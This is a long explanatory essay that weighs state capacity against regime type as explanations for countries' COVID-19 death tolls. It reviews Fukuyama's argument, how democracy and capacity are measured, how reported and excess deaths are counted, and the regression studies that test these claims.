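# State Capacity versus Regime Type as the Explanation for Pandemic Performance

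## What is the claim that state capacity mattered more than regime type?

Governments got very different results against COVID-19, and people have argued since 2020 about why. Some point to regime type, meaning whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy, and others to state capacity, meaning how well state institutions can carry out what leaders decide. The best-known case for state capacity came from Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University. In a series of essays beginning in March 2020, he argued that capacity, trust and leadership explained which countries did well, and that regime type did not.

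The argument grew out of comparisons between China and Western democracies. In January 2020 China seemed to have failed. The authorities had punished the physician Li Wenliang for warning about the new virus, and when he died of the disease many commentators took the case as a lesson in how dictatorships handle bad news. Two months later the comparison had reversed. In a March essay for *The Atlantic*, reposted by the blog Strategic Study India, Fukuyama noted that Italy, with a twentieth of China's population, already had more deaths than China officially reported, and that President Trump had insisted until mid-March that the United States had the disease under control. By June The Economist, in *Democracies contain epidemics most effectively* (2020), put confirmed deaths above 300 per million people in both America and the European Union, while China's official rate was 99% lower.

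Both governments made use of the contrast between China and the United States. Rachel Kleinfeld (2020), in *Do Authoritarian or Democratic Countries Handle Pandemics Better?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described an English-language propaganda campaign in which Beijing credited its success to high-tech authoritarianism, and a rival campaign in which Trump blamed Chinese censorship for the whole disaster. Fukuyama, in *The Geopolitics of Covid*, conceded that most people were judging the two systems by these two countries, and that American democracy did not come out of the comparison well. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides how they choose their rulers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Fukuyama therefore looked at more countries.

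### Fukuyama's argument

In his *Atlantic* essay, Fukuyama argued that no set of laws written in advance can cover a new threat, so every political system, democratic or not, gives its executive branch discretion in an emergency. The outcome then depends on the judgement of the people who hold that discretion and on whether the public goes along with them. Fukuyama therefore considered trust in government the most important factor, and said it depends on two things. Citizens have to believe that officials are expert and impartial, as the Federal Reserve's staff were during the 2008 financial crisis. They also have to trust the person at the top, as Americans trusted Lincoln and Roosevelt in wartime.

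Fukuyama also rejected the idea that democratic governments are inherently weak. He argued that all modern states have a powerful executive, which liberal democracies constrain with courts, a legislature and elections. He thought the United States might be slow to start but could probably match most authoritarian governments once it was moving. He also acknowledged that democracies have power that lasts longer because voters have legitimated it, and that they can draw on citizens' ideas in a way that China cannot. These advantages are slightly at odds with the essay's conclusion that regime type is not what matters in the end.

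By the summer of 2020, Fukuyama was explaining pandemic performance by three factors: state capacity, social trust and leadership. In *The Pandemic and Political Order* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020; reprinted in *Majalla*), he wrote that countries with all three had done impressively, while those with a dysfunctional state, a polarized society or a poor leader had done badly. Capacity was therefore necessary but not sufficient. The United States had vast potential capacity, he wrote, but failed because its divisions and its president kept the state from using it.

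Fukuyama used "state capacity" to mean a qualified and well-resourced public health bureaucracy. He argued that trust matters because people put up with quarantine only if they think the government is competent and legitimate, and that leadership matters because a leader can stop a capable state from acting. The heads of government in the United States, Brazil, Belarus, Nicaragua and Turkmenistan, for example, all spent long periods denying that there was a crisis. South Korea instead delegated the response to a career health official, Jeong Eun-kyeong, who became one of the most trusted people in the country. In a 2020 interview with the news site The China Project, Fukuyama added that trust in an incompetent leader makes things worse.

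The evidence consisted of examples. Put together, the essays and the interview from 2020 give this list.

| | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | China, Singapore, Vietnam | Belarus, Russia, Turkmenistan |
| Democracies | Denmark, Germany, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan | Brazil, Italy, United States |

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also cites India, whose government announced a sudden nationwide shutdown without a plan for tens of millions of migrant workers. Many of them then carried the virus home to their villages.

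A year later, Fukuyama and Luis Felipe López-Calva, the United Nations Development Programme's director for Latin America and the Caribbean, restated the argument in a Project Syndicate article, *Pandemics and Political Performance* (2021). They distinguished trust in government from trust between citizens, and said that low trust combined with polarization had been devastating in many countries. They cited Brazil to show that capacity is not enough, since its health sector had made strong progress before the pandemic. They also stressed leaders' incentives, saying that some politicians saw the virus mainly as a threat to their careers and made policy accordingly.

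Others made arguments similar to Fukuyama's, at least one of them before he did. On 17 March 2020 the political scientist Sofia Fenner, in *State, Regime, Government, and Society in COVID-19 Response*, sorted countries by regime type, state capacity, leadership response and public compliance, and found the best early outcomes in high-capacity states of both regime types. Kleinfeld reached a similar view two weeks later and added a factor that was not among Fukuyama's three, noting that Taiwan, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore had all learned from the SARS epidemic of 2003. *COVID-19 and the Regime Type Fallacy* (2020), an essay in The American Interest, added the size of the country and the state of its media. In January 2021 a commentator in The Japan Times wrote that experts now conceded the point about regime type.

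They may have conceded it too quickly. A table like the one above shows that results varied a lot within each regime type, but not that the averages were equal. Fukuyama also picked the cases by hand, in the first months of a pandemic that lasted years, and relied on official death counts that some governments had reason to understate. And because a country can fail by lacking any one of capacity, trust or leadership, it is nearly always possible to find the missing one afterwards. The argument needs a test on many countries, with all three scored independently of how the pandemic went.

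### The two views Fukuyama opposed

The case for autocracy rests on speed and force. On 23 January 2020 the Chinese government locked down Wuhan and the other large cities of Hubei province. The political scientist David Stasavage points out in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020) that the Communist Party did not have to prove that the order was legal or defend it in court. Vietnam closed its border links with China very early, and Singapore traced contacts on a scale that most democracies did not attempt. Early studies that found more COVID-19 deaths in democracies seemed to support this "efficient autocracy" view, which *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* contrasts with the doubts of democracy's defenders. Democracies also used coercion, which weakens this argument. Kleinfeld observed that Italy soon confined 60 million people and India 1.3 billion,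 and that Italy and the United States also had criminal penalties for breaking quarantine. People did not always obey. In Lombardy, movement continued at about 40% of its normal level even as police charged tens of thousands of Italians.

The case for democracy rests on information and accountability. The economist Amartya Sen argued that rulers can ignore famine if they control the press, but not if they face newspapers and elections. The same should be true of epidemics, and the suppressed warnings in Wuhan fit this argument. Leslie Vinjamuri (2020), in *Why Democracies Do Better at Surviving Pandemics*, added that democracies were showing they could innovate and adapt. The Economist analysed epidemics from 1960 to 2019 and found that, among countries of similar wealth, death rates tended to be lowest where most people could vote in free and fair elections. It also cited Oxford researchers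 who estimated that movement fell 35% more in democracies in response to lockdown policies, after adjusting for wealth and other characteristics. But the spring of 2020 is evidence against this view, because news of the virus circulated freely in Europe and America for weeks and many governments did little in response.

Stasavage thinks that both sides are partly right, because regime type matters a good deal but has opposing effects. Autocracies with capable states can act fast but can also hide bad news, while democracies find both hard. He traces this pattern back about a thousand years. In 862 a Tang emperor let two provinces starve and went on requisitioning their grain for the army. In 1012 the Song emperor Zhenzong relieved a famine in the Yangtze valley by sending thirty thousand bushels of drought-resistant rice seed, along with officials to teach farmers to grow it. Edward II of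 England, facing the famine of 1315 with a parliament and only a few dozen officials, could neither hide the problem nor do much about it. An autocracy without a capable state should be able to hide bad news but unable to act fast, and Stasavage's example is Burundi, which expelled World Health Organization officials.

### What the terms mean and how researchers measure them

Regime type concerns the rules by which people gain power, above all whether they must win free and contested elections and whether citizens have the liberties that such elections require. Some writers, such as Fenner, sort countries into two classes. Most statistical work uses a scale, most commonly the electoral democracy index, or Polyarchy, from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines five scores: whether elections decide who governs, whether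 they are clean, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and the share of adults with the right to vote.

Half of the index is a weighted average of those scores, in which clean elections and the two freedoms count for a quarter each and the other two for an eighth each. The other half is the product of all five scores, which is low if any one of them is low. A country with 0.9 on everything gets about 0.75. In a country whose elections are mostly a formality, every adult may still be allowed to vote for every office, which gives it a 1 on those two scores. If it has 0.2 for clean elections and 0.3 for each of the freedoms, it gets only 0.23.

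Most of V-Dem's underlying scores come from country experts, usually five or more for each question. A statistical model reconciles their disagreements and gives a margin of uncertainty. The current release, version 16, came out in March 2026. When researchers divide the scale into two classes, the placement of borderline countries can change a result. Stasavage notes, for example, that V-Dem classified the Philippines as an "electoral autocracy" even though voters had elected Rodrigo Duterte.

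State capacity is the ability of state institutions to carry out the policies that leaders choose, across the whole territory and against resistance. The concept does not cover whether those policies are wise. Pandemic research repeatedly uses three measures of state capacity, which capture slightly different things.

V-Dem's score for impartial administration measures how fairly officials behave, and only indirectly how much they can get done. Experts rate how far public officials respect the law, from 0, where arbitrary or biased administration is rampant, to 4, where it is very limited.

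The World Bank's index of government effectiveness is broader. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) define it in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* as perceptions of the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking, and of the credibility of a government's decisions. The Bank takes these perceptions from existing surveys of households and firms and from expert assessments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ideology or recent events can influence perceptions, and people may also assume that a rich country is well run. In December 2025 the Bank changed its method, moved to a scale from 0 to 100 and recalculated every year back to 1996, so the figures in older studies will not match those now on its website.

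Hanson and Sigman, in *The State Capacity Dataset*, try to avoid some of these problems. They take 21 indicators of the state's ability to raise revenue, to coerce and to administer, and use a statistical model to estimate a single underlying level of capacity for each of 177 countries between 1960 and 2015. Some of the indicators are statistics, such as tax revenue as a share of the economy, how often the country holds a census and how many police officers it has. Others are expert ratings, such as V-Dem's impartiality score. Hanson and Sigman deliberately left out anything that reflects elections or democratic accountability. This is important here because a capacity index that partly measures democracy can't be used to separate the effects of the two. The drawback is that the series stops five years before the pandemic.

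None of these indices measures what Fukuyama described, a well-staffed public health bureaucracy. A state can be excellent at collecting taxes and have no plan for a respiratory virus. So if general capacity fails to predict deaths, a defender of the argument can reply, perhaps correctly, that the indices missed the relevant kind of capacity.

Researchers measure trust through surveys. Trust in government is the share of people who say they have confidence in their national government. Interpersonal trust, also called social trust, is the share who say that most people can be trusted. Fukuyama wrote first of trust in government in *The Atlantic* and then of social trust in *Foreign Affairs*, though in the second essay he still described a government that citizens trust and listen to. The two measures can differ, since people may trust their neighbours but distrust their government. Surveys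 can also mislead in autocracies, where some respondents may give the answer that seems safe. Kleinfeld cites polling by the firm Edelman in which China's government was by far the most trusted by its own population.

Leadership means the head of government's decisions and public statements during the crisis, as distinct from the institutions that person leads. It has no standard index. Fenner scored leaders on whether they took the outbreak seriously from the start and directed the state to deal with it. This is sensible, but a researcher who already knows the death toll will find it hard to score a leader fairly.

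### What a regression can and cannot separate

Most tests of the argument are cross-country regressions. The idea is simple enough. Give each country a row in a table, with the outcome, say deaths per 100,000 people, in one column and the suspected causes in the others. Then find the set of weights that best reproduces the deaths column from the rest:

deaths = a + b × democracy + c × capacity + d × age + e × income + error

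The weight b estimates how many more or fewer deaths go with one extra unit of democracy among countries with the same capacity, age structure and income. The factors the researcher holds equal are called control variables. They are included because democracies tend to be richer and have older populations than autocracies, and COVID-19 killed mostly old people. If the researcher left out age, deaths that result from having an older population would be wrongly attributed to democracy.

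The method is limited by the available data. There are fewer than two hundred countries, their governments were not randomly assigned, and capable states also tend to be rich, so there are often few cases that help separate the effects of two causes. If the analysis omits an important factor, such as experience with SARS, that factor's effect will be attributed to other variables. Control variables also cannot correct for deliberately misreported deaths.

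### Four different claims

The claim that state capacity mattered and regime type didn't can mean at least four things, and writers shift between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph.

1. Regime type had no effect on how countries did.
2. Regime type had an effect, but a smaller one than state capacity.
3. The effect of regime type depended on how capable the state was.
4. Regime type had its effect through state capacity.

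In his least qualified sentences, Fukuyama claims that regime type had no effect. To support that, a study would have to estimate the effect of democracy as close to zero, with a narrow margin of error. A result that is not statistically significant isn't enough, because with so few countries the margin of error can easily include a large effect. Even if the average effect were zero, regime type could still have mattered. If Stasavage is right that autocracies gain from speed and lose from secrecy, the gains and losses could cancel out. Fukuyama's own forecast in *The Atlantic* also implies that regime type matters, since he expected outcomes to vary among democracies but probably less than among autocracies. Testing that forecast would mean comparing the spread of outcomes within each group rather than the averages.

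The weaker reading, that capacity had the larger effect, is closer to the phrase "crucial determinant", which Fukuyama also used. Testing it requires a common unit, because a point on a democracy scale can't be compared directly with a point on a capacity scale. Researchers usually estimate how much deaths change when each factor changes by one standard deviation, the typical distance of a country from the average. Even then, the comparison tends to favor the better-measured factor, because random error in a measure usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. If capacity has a larger effect than democracy with one index but a smaller effect with another, the study has not shown much about either factor.

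Testing whether the effect of democracy depends on state capacity requires a regression with an interaction term, which is democracy multiplied by capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capacity runs from 0 to 4, and that democracy adds 20 deaths per 100,000 people in the weakest states, makes no difference in the middle and prevents 20 in the strongest. The average effect across all countries is zero, so a researcher who left out the interaction term would report that regime type did not matter, even though it mattered nearly everywhere. Researchers using excess deaths, which count all deaths above the normal number, have since reported that democracy helped most where states were capable.

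The claim that regime type works through capacity is the hardest to test and would do the most damage to the original argument if true. It makes capacity a mediator, meaning that democracy affects deaths by changing capacity. If decades of democracy raise a country's capacity by one point, each point saves 50 lives per 100,000, and democracy has no other effect, then a regression that holds capacity constant will estimate the effect of democracy at zero. A regression without capacity will estimate it at 50 lives saved per 100,000. Both estimates are correct. The first measures what democracy adds at a given level of capacity, and the second measures its total effect, provided that nothing else confounds the comparison.

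Only historical evidence can show whether countries that became democratic went on to build better administrations, or whether capable states came first and made democracy easier to sustain. If capacity came first, it is right to hold it constant when comparing regimes. Democracy may not always help build capacity. Stasavage argues that voters tend to reward politicians for relief after a disaster and not for preventing one, so elected governments may underinvest in the capacity a pandemic calls for. Fukuyama and López-Calva, however, describe limited capacity, low trust and poor leadership as warning signs of democratic deterioration. If so, these three factors partly reflect how well a democracy has been working, and a country's regime began to shape its pandemic performance long before the virus arrived.

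## How can anyone tell which governments did well?

Any test of Fukuyama's argument needs a measure of how well each government did, and changing the measure can reverse the result. Many early studies used reported deaths, those that governments attributed to COVID-19. Pablos-Méndez, Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality*, compared countries' reported deaths up to the end of 2020 and found that the more democratic countries had done worse. Their final regression covered 133 countries and held constant age, obesity, political stability, past SARS outbreaks, and the strictness and timing of lockdowns. Even so, a country one standard deviation higher on a democracy index had more than twice as many reported deaths per million people.

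Countries with better-rated governments seemed to do worse too. When tested one at a time, the World Bank's government effectiveness index, the number of doctors per head and the Global Health Security Index, an expert ranking of epidemic preparedness, were all associated with more deaths. So was a measure of bureaucratic inefficiency. Since death counts rose with both effective government and inefficient bureaucracy, they probably reflect something else, such as a country's wealth, the age of its population or how carefully it counts its dead.

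### Why reported deaths mislead

A COVID-19 death enters the official count only if someone diagnoses the infection, a doctor records it as the cause, and the government publishes the figure. Weak states often fail at the diagnosis. Peru at first counted only people who had tested positive, and it had few tests. When it began to include people with symptoms or a known contact, its toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764 (Knutsen and Kolvani 2022, *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data*). In Ecuador, confirmed COVID-19 deaths in 2020 were only about a fifth of the deaths above the normal number.

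Other governments seem to have kept the count low on purpose. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021, and it stopped publishing its total number of deaths (Neumayer and Plümper 2022, *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage*). Passport records later obtained by hackers suggested that the true toll for the year to March 2021 was about 14 times the official one. Tajikistan had reported 90 deaths by April 2021, but its death records pointed to about 9,000, or about 100 times as many. The ratio was about 7 for Egypt and about 4 for Russia (Badman, Wu and colleagues 2021, *Blessing or Curse of Democracy*).

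Intent to hide deaths is hard to prove in any one country. Neumayer and Plümper say their own method cannot prove it, except for Belarus. The evidence across many countries is stronger. In *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, Karlinsky and Shayo (2026) collected death records by hand from 134 countries and concluded that between 45% and 55% of governments misreported their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. Together these countries reported 5.08 million deaths, but the actual number was about 12.47 million. Differences in the capacity to diagnose and report deaths explain only a minor part of the misreporting. It was worse where governments faced few constraints and in countries with a communist past, which fits the idea that autocracies hide deaths. Knutsen and Kolvani likewise put the average undercount in autocracies at about three times that in democracies. But Karlinsky and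 Shayo also found more misreporting in countries that held elections during the pandemic, so elections may tempt governments to hide deaths.

Some undercounting may be innocent. Karlinsky and Shayo allow that officials in some countries may refuse to attribute a death to COVID-19 unless they are certain, according to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World’s Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*. Russia's regions offer a way to check, because they share laws and a language, and in 2020 the Kremlin left the response to their governors. Research published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, found that the size of the undercount varied with the strength of civil society and the quality of each region's institutions. Rich democracies miss deaths too. The United States failed to count more than 150,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, probably outside hospitals, according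 to a *Science Advances* paper described in HIFA's *Global Health Now* (2026), a bulletin on a health information forum.

### Excess deaths

Researchers avoid having to decide what caused each death by counting excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic. In an invented country of 5 million people, 50,000 people died in 2015, and the number rose by 500 each year to 52,000 in 2019. At that rate, expected deaths are 52,500 in 2020 and 53,000 in 2021. If 55,000 people died in 2020 and 60,000 in 2021, the excess is 2,500 plus 7,000, or 9,500 deaths, which is 190 per 100,000 people. If the government reported 6,000 COVID-19 deaths, it missed more than a third of the excess deaths.

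Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used this method on 59 countries. Other researchers compare each year's deaths with the average of the previous four or five years. In the invented country that average is 51,000, so the excess becomes 13,000 deaths, over a third more than under the first method. Using the average makes countries with ageing populations look worse than they were, because their deaths were already rising.

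Excess deaths include people who died of something else because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go. Deaths the pandemic prevented offset COVID-19 deaths in the total. Influenza, for example, almost disappeared for two winters, and Norway and New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected. Including these other effects is mostly an advantage when judging a government, since its policies influenced them too. But a war or natural disaster will also raise the number unless the researcher corrects for it.

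Countries' rankings change a great deal when excess deaths replace reported deaths. Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps Between Official and Excess COVID-19 Mortality Measures*, sorted countries into quarters from best to worst, and three-fifths of them changed quarters when the ranking used excess deaths. Neumayer and Plümper ran the same regression on both measures for 93 countries with good record-keeping. More democratic countries had somewhat more reported deaths and somewhat fewer excess deaths, though both results were only marginally significant.

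### Four sets of estimates

Measuring excess deaths requires a reliable count of all deaths, and many countries have none. The Economist could obtain such data for only 84 of the 156 countries with at least a million people, and NDTV reports that only a third of countries meet the World Health Organization (WHO) standard for mortality data. The four main sources of estimates deal with the gaps differently. They are the World Mortality Dataset, compiled by Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak, and models from WHO, The Economist and the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs the Global Burden of Disease study.

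| Source | What it does where death records are missing |
|---|---|
| World Mortality Dataset | Leaves the country out |
| WHO | Predicts deaths with a model that uses reported COVID-19 deaths, among other things |
| IHME | Predicts deaths from reported COVID-19 deaths, infection rates, age, the quality of health care and the quality of death registration, among other things |
| The Economist | Predicts deaths from 121 indicators, including scores for democracy |

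WHO and The Economist have fairly similar estimates of worldwide excess deaths. WHO estimated nearly 15 million for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million (Global Issues, *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19*, 2022). The Economist's estimate had reached almost 17 million by November 2021. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) extends the period to the end of 2023 and gives 22.1 million excess deaths, compared with 7.0 million reported deaths.

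Estimates for a single country can disagree badly. In spring 2021 Badman and colleagues found that IHME's figures ran 1.5 to 2 times above those in the World Mortality Dataset. For Japan, IHME's toll was more than ten times the reported one and up to five times other estimates of excess deaths. Badman and colleagues suspected that IHME had not allowed enough for Japan's very old population, and they did not use its data. Had IHME been right, Japan, one of Fukuyama's successful democracies, would have looked much less successful. WHO's estimates have a problem with Turkey. Its government stopped publishing total deaths, and Neumayer and Plümper think that it also understated COVID-19 deaths, perhaps to reassure tourists. If they are right, a model that relies on the reported figure will put the toll too low.

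The Economist's estimates of excess deaths are difficult to use in the dispute over regime type because measures of democracy are among the model's inputs. The model fits the relationship between 121 indicators and excess deaths in countries with good records, then applies it to other countries. The indicators include V-Dem's scores for liberal democracy and freedom of expression, and ratings from Freedom House and Polity. If the less democratic countries with good records had more excess deaths than their other characteristics would suggest, the model could give Eritrea a higher estimate partly because it is a dictatorship. A researcher who used these estimates to test whether dictatorships had more excess deaths would then partly be finding a relationship already built into them.

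Knutsen and Kolvani used The Economist's estimates and acknowledge the problem. They point out that political scores are a modest share of the indicators and that the direction of any bias is unclear. That is fair, but even a few indicators can strongly affect such a model's estimates. IHME's published list of inputs has no democracy score, but IHME does use the quality of health care and of death registration. Both are close to measures of state capacity, so using IHME's estimates to test the effect of capacity is also partly circular.

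The safest tests use only countries that register their deaths, but this excludes many poor autocracies. When Neumayer and Plümper added the countries and months for which WHO had to predict deaths, the link between democracy and a smaller undercount weakened by about two-fifths, which they think may partly reflect WHO's use of reported deaths. Model predictions are also very uncertain. The notes to the published code for The Economist's *covid-19-the-economist-global-excess-deaths-model* warn against focusing on the central estimate unless the range around it is very narrow, but most regressions use only the central estimate.

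### Old and young populations

Because COVID-19 killed mostly old people, researchers also have to adjust death rates for age. In the comparison by Pablos-Méndez and colleagues, the median share of people over 65 was about 20% in the West (the European Union, the United States and Canada) and 7.5% in the East (South-East Asia and the Western Pacific). As an example with invented risks, the virus might infect a tenth of each population and kill 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.05% of the rest. A country with the Western median would then lose 104 people per 100,000 and one with the Eastern median 42, although both let the virus spread equally.

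Age standardization removes this difference. A researcher takes each country's death rate within each age group and calculates what its overall death rate would be with a standard mix of ages. The two invented countries would then have the same death rate. The adjustment matters, but age can explain only part of the gap, because median reported deaths for 2020 were 114 times higher in the West.

Proper standardization needs deaths by age, which Pablos-Méndez and colleagues could not find in any public source for all their countries. Many researchers therefore add the median age, or the share of people over 65, as a control variable. Jang and colleagues instead divide excess deaths by expected deaths, which partly adjusts for age because older countries have more expected deaths. In the invented country of 5 million, the excess of 9,500 is 9% of the deaths expected over two years. But a country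 where many people die needlessly in normal years has more expected deaths to divide by, so it looks better.

Adjusting for such differences can make the effect of regime type disappear. Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021), in *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, studied reported deaths in 137 countries over the first 50 days of each country's epidemic. By day 50, the death rate in democracies was 7.3 times that in autocracies. Once they controlled for income, hospital beds, age, air pollution, geography and a few other characteristics, the difference fell to almost zero. Geography, and age and pollution taken together, made the most difference. Adding the strictness of lockdowns changed almost nothing, which is evidence against the view that autocracies did better by enforcing social distancing. Cassan and Van Steenvoort also took the disappearance of the gap as a sign that autocracies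 were not hiding more deaths. That is less convincing, since autocracies that hid deaths but also had more of them could report the same rate.

### When to stop counting

The studies of regime type described so far all stop by the end of 2021. That cutoff matters because Jang and colleagues found that emerging economies had higher excess deaths than advanced ones in 2020 and 2021, but no consistent difference from 2022. Counting later years would still offset few of the early deaths. University of Hong Kong researchers studied 34 countries and found that only a small share of the losses were among frail people who would have died soon anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *Covid Left Lasting Rise in Deaths in Rich Countries, Study Shows* (2026).

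Judging performance over a longer period matters most for countries that had so far kept the virus out. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues warned that Asia remained extremely vulnerable until it had vaccinated enough people, and deaths were already rising in Taiwan, Japan and Thailand in 2021.

China is the main example. By April 2021 it had reported 4,636 deaths, about 0.3 per 100,000 people. Estimates for Hubei province early in the pandemic range from 6,000 to 36,000 deaths, against 4,512 reported, but Badman and colleagues judged the official national figure to be consistent with the evidence on excess deaths. In December 2022, the government abruptly dropped its "zero-COVID" controls while many of its oldest citizens had not had a booster, and the virus spread through most of the country within weeks.

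Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths that followed. Chinese officials had earlier told the World Mortality Dataset's compilers that they did not have the data needed to calculate excess deaths, so estimates of the wave rest on models and partial records and differ widely. China's ranking depends heavily on the number. In a population of 1.4 billion, each million deaths adds about 70 per 100,000, roughly the median that Western countries reported for 2020 alone. A toll of that size would have taken China out of the group with the world's lowest death rates, though it could still have done better than countries that had several bad years. A study that stops in September 2021, as Knutsen and Kolvani's main analysis does, includes the benefit of delaying infections but leaves out what happened when the delay ended.

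### Money and liberty

Governments were also trying to protect livelihoods and, in some cases, freedoms, and a ranking by deaths ignores both. Suppose that one country loses 100 people per 100,000 and 3% of a year's income, and another loses 40 people per 100,000 and 8%. If income is $40,000 per person, the second country gave up an extra $200 million per 100,000 people to save 60 lives, or about $3.3 million for each. Whether it did better depends on whether a life is worth more than that, which can't be determined by regression. Governments also don't cause all of the income lost in a pandemic, because frightened people stay at home without an order.

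Saving lives did not always mean giving up more freedom. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues compared the strictness of government rules on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first three months of 2020, the median was 32 in the East and 20 in the West. By the last three months, the West was stricter, at 62 against 50, after failing to stop the early spread. The scale does not measure how harshly police enforced the rules, and severe lockdowns in China continued long after 2020. Knutsen and Kolvani cite research by Edgell and colleagues, who found that enforcing quarantine violently or jailing journalists did not lower COVID-19 death rates.

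## Did countries with more capable states lose fewer people?

State capacity can save lives only through practical work that some governments do better than others. Officials have to find and isolate infected people, get staff and equipment to the right hospitals, and know how many people are dying.

### How a capable state saves lives

Many infected people had mild symptoms or none, which made them hard to find. *Containment or bad detection?* (Belmonte and Magnani, 2025) stresses that undocumented cases drove much of the spread, so a government that tested only people who turned up at hospital missed many of those passing on the virus. Wider testing takes laboratories, reagents and trained staff, and tracing takes people who can reach each patient's contacts within a day or two.

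Modest differences in how well officials do this can determine whether a state ends an outbreak or only slows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person infects two others if nobody intervenes, and that isolating someone prevents 80% of the infections they would cause. If officials find half of all infected people in time, each case leads to 1.2 new ones on average, and an outbreak of 100 cases grows to about 620 after ten rounds of infection. If they find 70%, each case leads to 0.88 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks to fewer than 30.

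The people officials find then have to stay at home. *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses* (Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge, 2024) points out that an order to close schools is hard to defy because the school is shut, but anyone can ignore a stay-at-home order that the state doesn't enforce. Enforcement has limits when people live on a daily wage, as India's migrant workers showed in 2020. Paying people to stay at home takes money and a reliable record of whom to pay. *When we talk about state capacity to deal with Covid* (2022), a London School of Economics blog post, shows that countries that collected more tax relative to their income had markedly lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. This is a simple correlation, and wealth could account for some of it, since richer countries generally collect more tax.

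Hospitals also need protective equipment, beds and nurses in the places where the outbreak is worst. Many governments tried to acquire these after the crisis had begun. Auerbach and her co-authors argue that money alone was not enough, because an organisation has to know what to order and where to send it. They also argue that states which started with more capacity could add to it faster.

The rest of a pandemic response depends on accurate counts, because officials who know where infections are rising can send tests and nurses there. Countries differ widely in their ability to count. Belmonte and Magnani cite a World Bank index of national statistical systems on which the United States scores 92.8 and Somalia 48.4. These differences make it harder for researchers to compare countries, because a state that finds more of its cases and deaths also appears to have more of them.

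### Why strong states reported more deaths

Early in the pandemic, reported deaths suggested that state capacity was useless or even harmful. Burundi, a weak state, had reported 0.1 deaths per million people, while Sweden, a strong one, had reported 575.3, according to *Headline data suggests low-income states are coping better with the pandemic*, an article on the political science blog The Loop. Gisselquist and Vaccaro (2021), in *COVID-19 and the state*, tried to explain this pattern using deaths reported up to 15 November 2020, just before vaccination began. They took their main measure of capacity from the German Development Institute, which scores countries from 0 to 1.

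More capable states tended to report more deaths per million (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect relationship). They also tended to be richer, have older populations and test far more people (the correlation with testing was 0.79). Gisselquist and Vaccaro ran a regression on 96 countries that held constant income, age, population density, number of tests and region, and the relationship between capacity and deaths reversed. Converted from logarithms, their estimate implies that a country 0.1 higher on the capacity scale had about 42% fewer reported deaths than an otherwise similar one, with a margin of error from roughly 17% to 59%. A second index, from the Fund for Peace, gave a similar result.

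This estimate is hard to interpret because it controls for testing. Testing raises the number of deaths a country reports, which is a good reason to hold it constant. But testing is also one way a capable state saves lives, so holding it constant hides some of the benefit of state capacity.

A country in East Asia and the Pacific reported less than a twentieth as many deaths as a country in Europe or Central Asia with the same capacity, income, age structure, density and testing. Six of the nine successes in Fukuyama's essays are in East Asia, and the capacity index leaves most of their advantage unexplained. They may have had a more specific kind of capacity, such as the epidemic controls that several of them built after SARS, or something else in common. Vietnam, Cuba and Uruguay did better than the model predicted even after it accounted for region, while South Africa, Indonesia and the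 Philippines did worse.

After allowing for wealth and other differences, Gisselquist and Vaccaro found that more capable states did not impose stricter rules or provide more generous support. Many were slow to act. Singapore closed its schools more than two months after its fifth confirmed case, whereas most weak states closed theirs before they had five cases. Papua New Guinea cancelled public events more than three weeks before its fifth case. Gisselquist and Vaccaro suggest that weak states may have been cautious because they knew they were vulnerable, or that the virus reached them later, when they could copy other countries. If capacity did reduce deaths, it probably did so by helping governments carry out their rules, which the strictness index doesn't measure.

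### Deaths per confirmed case

Two early studies seemed to give clearer support for capacity, but they used a weaker outcome measure. Liang, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19 mortality is negatively associated with test number and government effectiveness*, collected data on deaths per 100 confirmed cases on 13 June 2020 in 169 countries, 101 of which had enough data for the main regression. One more test per 100 people went with 8% fewer deaths per case, and one more hospital bed per 1,000 people with 15% fewer. A rise of 0.1 on the World Bank's government effectiveness index, which then ran from −2.5 to 2.5, went with 4% fewer. A rise of one point, about one standard deviation, therefore went with about a third fewer deaths per case.

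More testing can lower this ratio without saving anyone. Imagine two countries that each have 100,000 infections and 1,000 deaths. One confirms 10,000 of its infections and has a death rate of 10%, while the other confirms 50,000 and has a death rate of 2%. Liang and colleagues respond to this objection that the link with testing remained after they adjusted for the number of confirmed cases. That doesn't settle the matter, because the number of confirmed cases itself depends on testing. They also found that the link was strongest in poor countries and countries with ineffective governments, and took this as a sign that testing can make up for a weak state. But where tests are scarce, each additional one may uncover more mild cases. The ratio also leaves out everyone who never caught the virus, so it doesn't measure a government's success in preventing infections.

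*State capacity in responding to COVID-19* (Serikbayeva, Abdulla and Oskenbayev, 2020) used the same ratio, as of 21 May 2020, to sort about 140 countries into those with fewer than 2 deaths per 100 cases, those with 2 to 6 and those with more than 6. Government effectiveness had almost no raw correlation with the death rate (0.08). After adjusting only for how free a country was, each extra point of effectiveness went with 34% lower odds of being in the worst group. After also adjusting for age, doctors, hospital beds, testing policy and stay-at-home orders, the odds were 54% lower.

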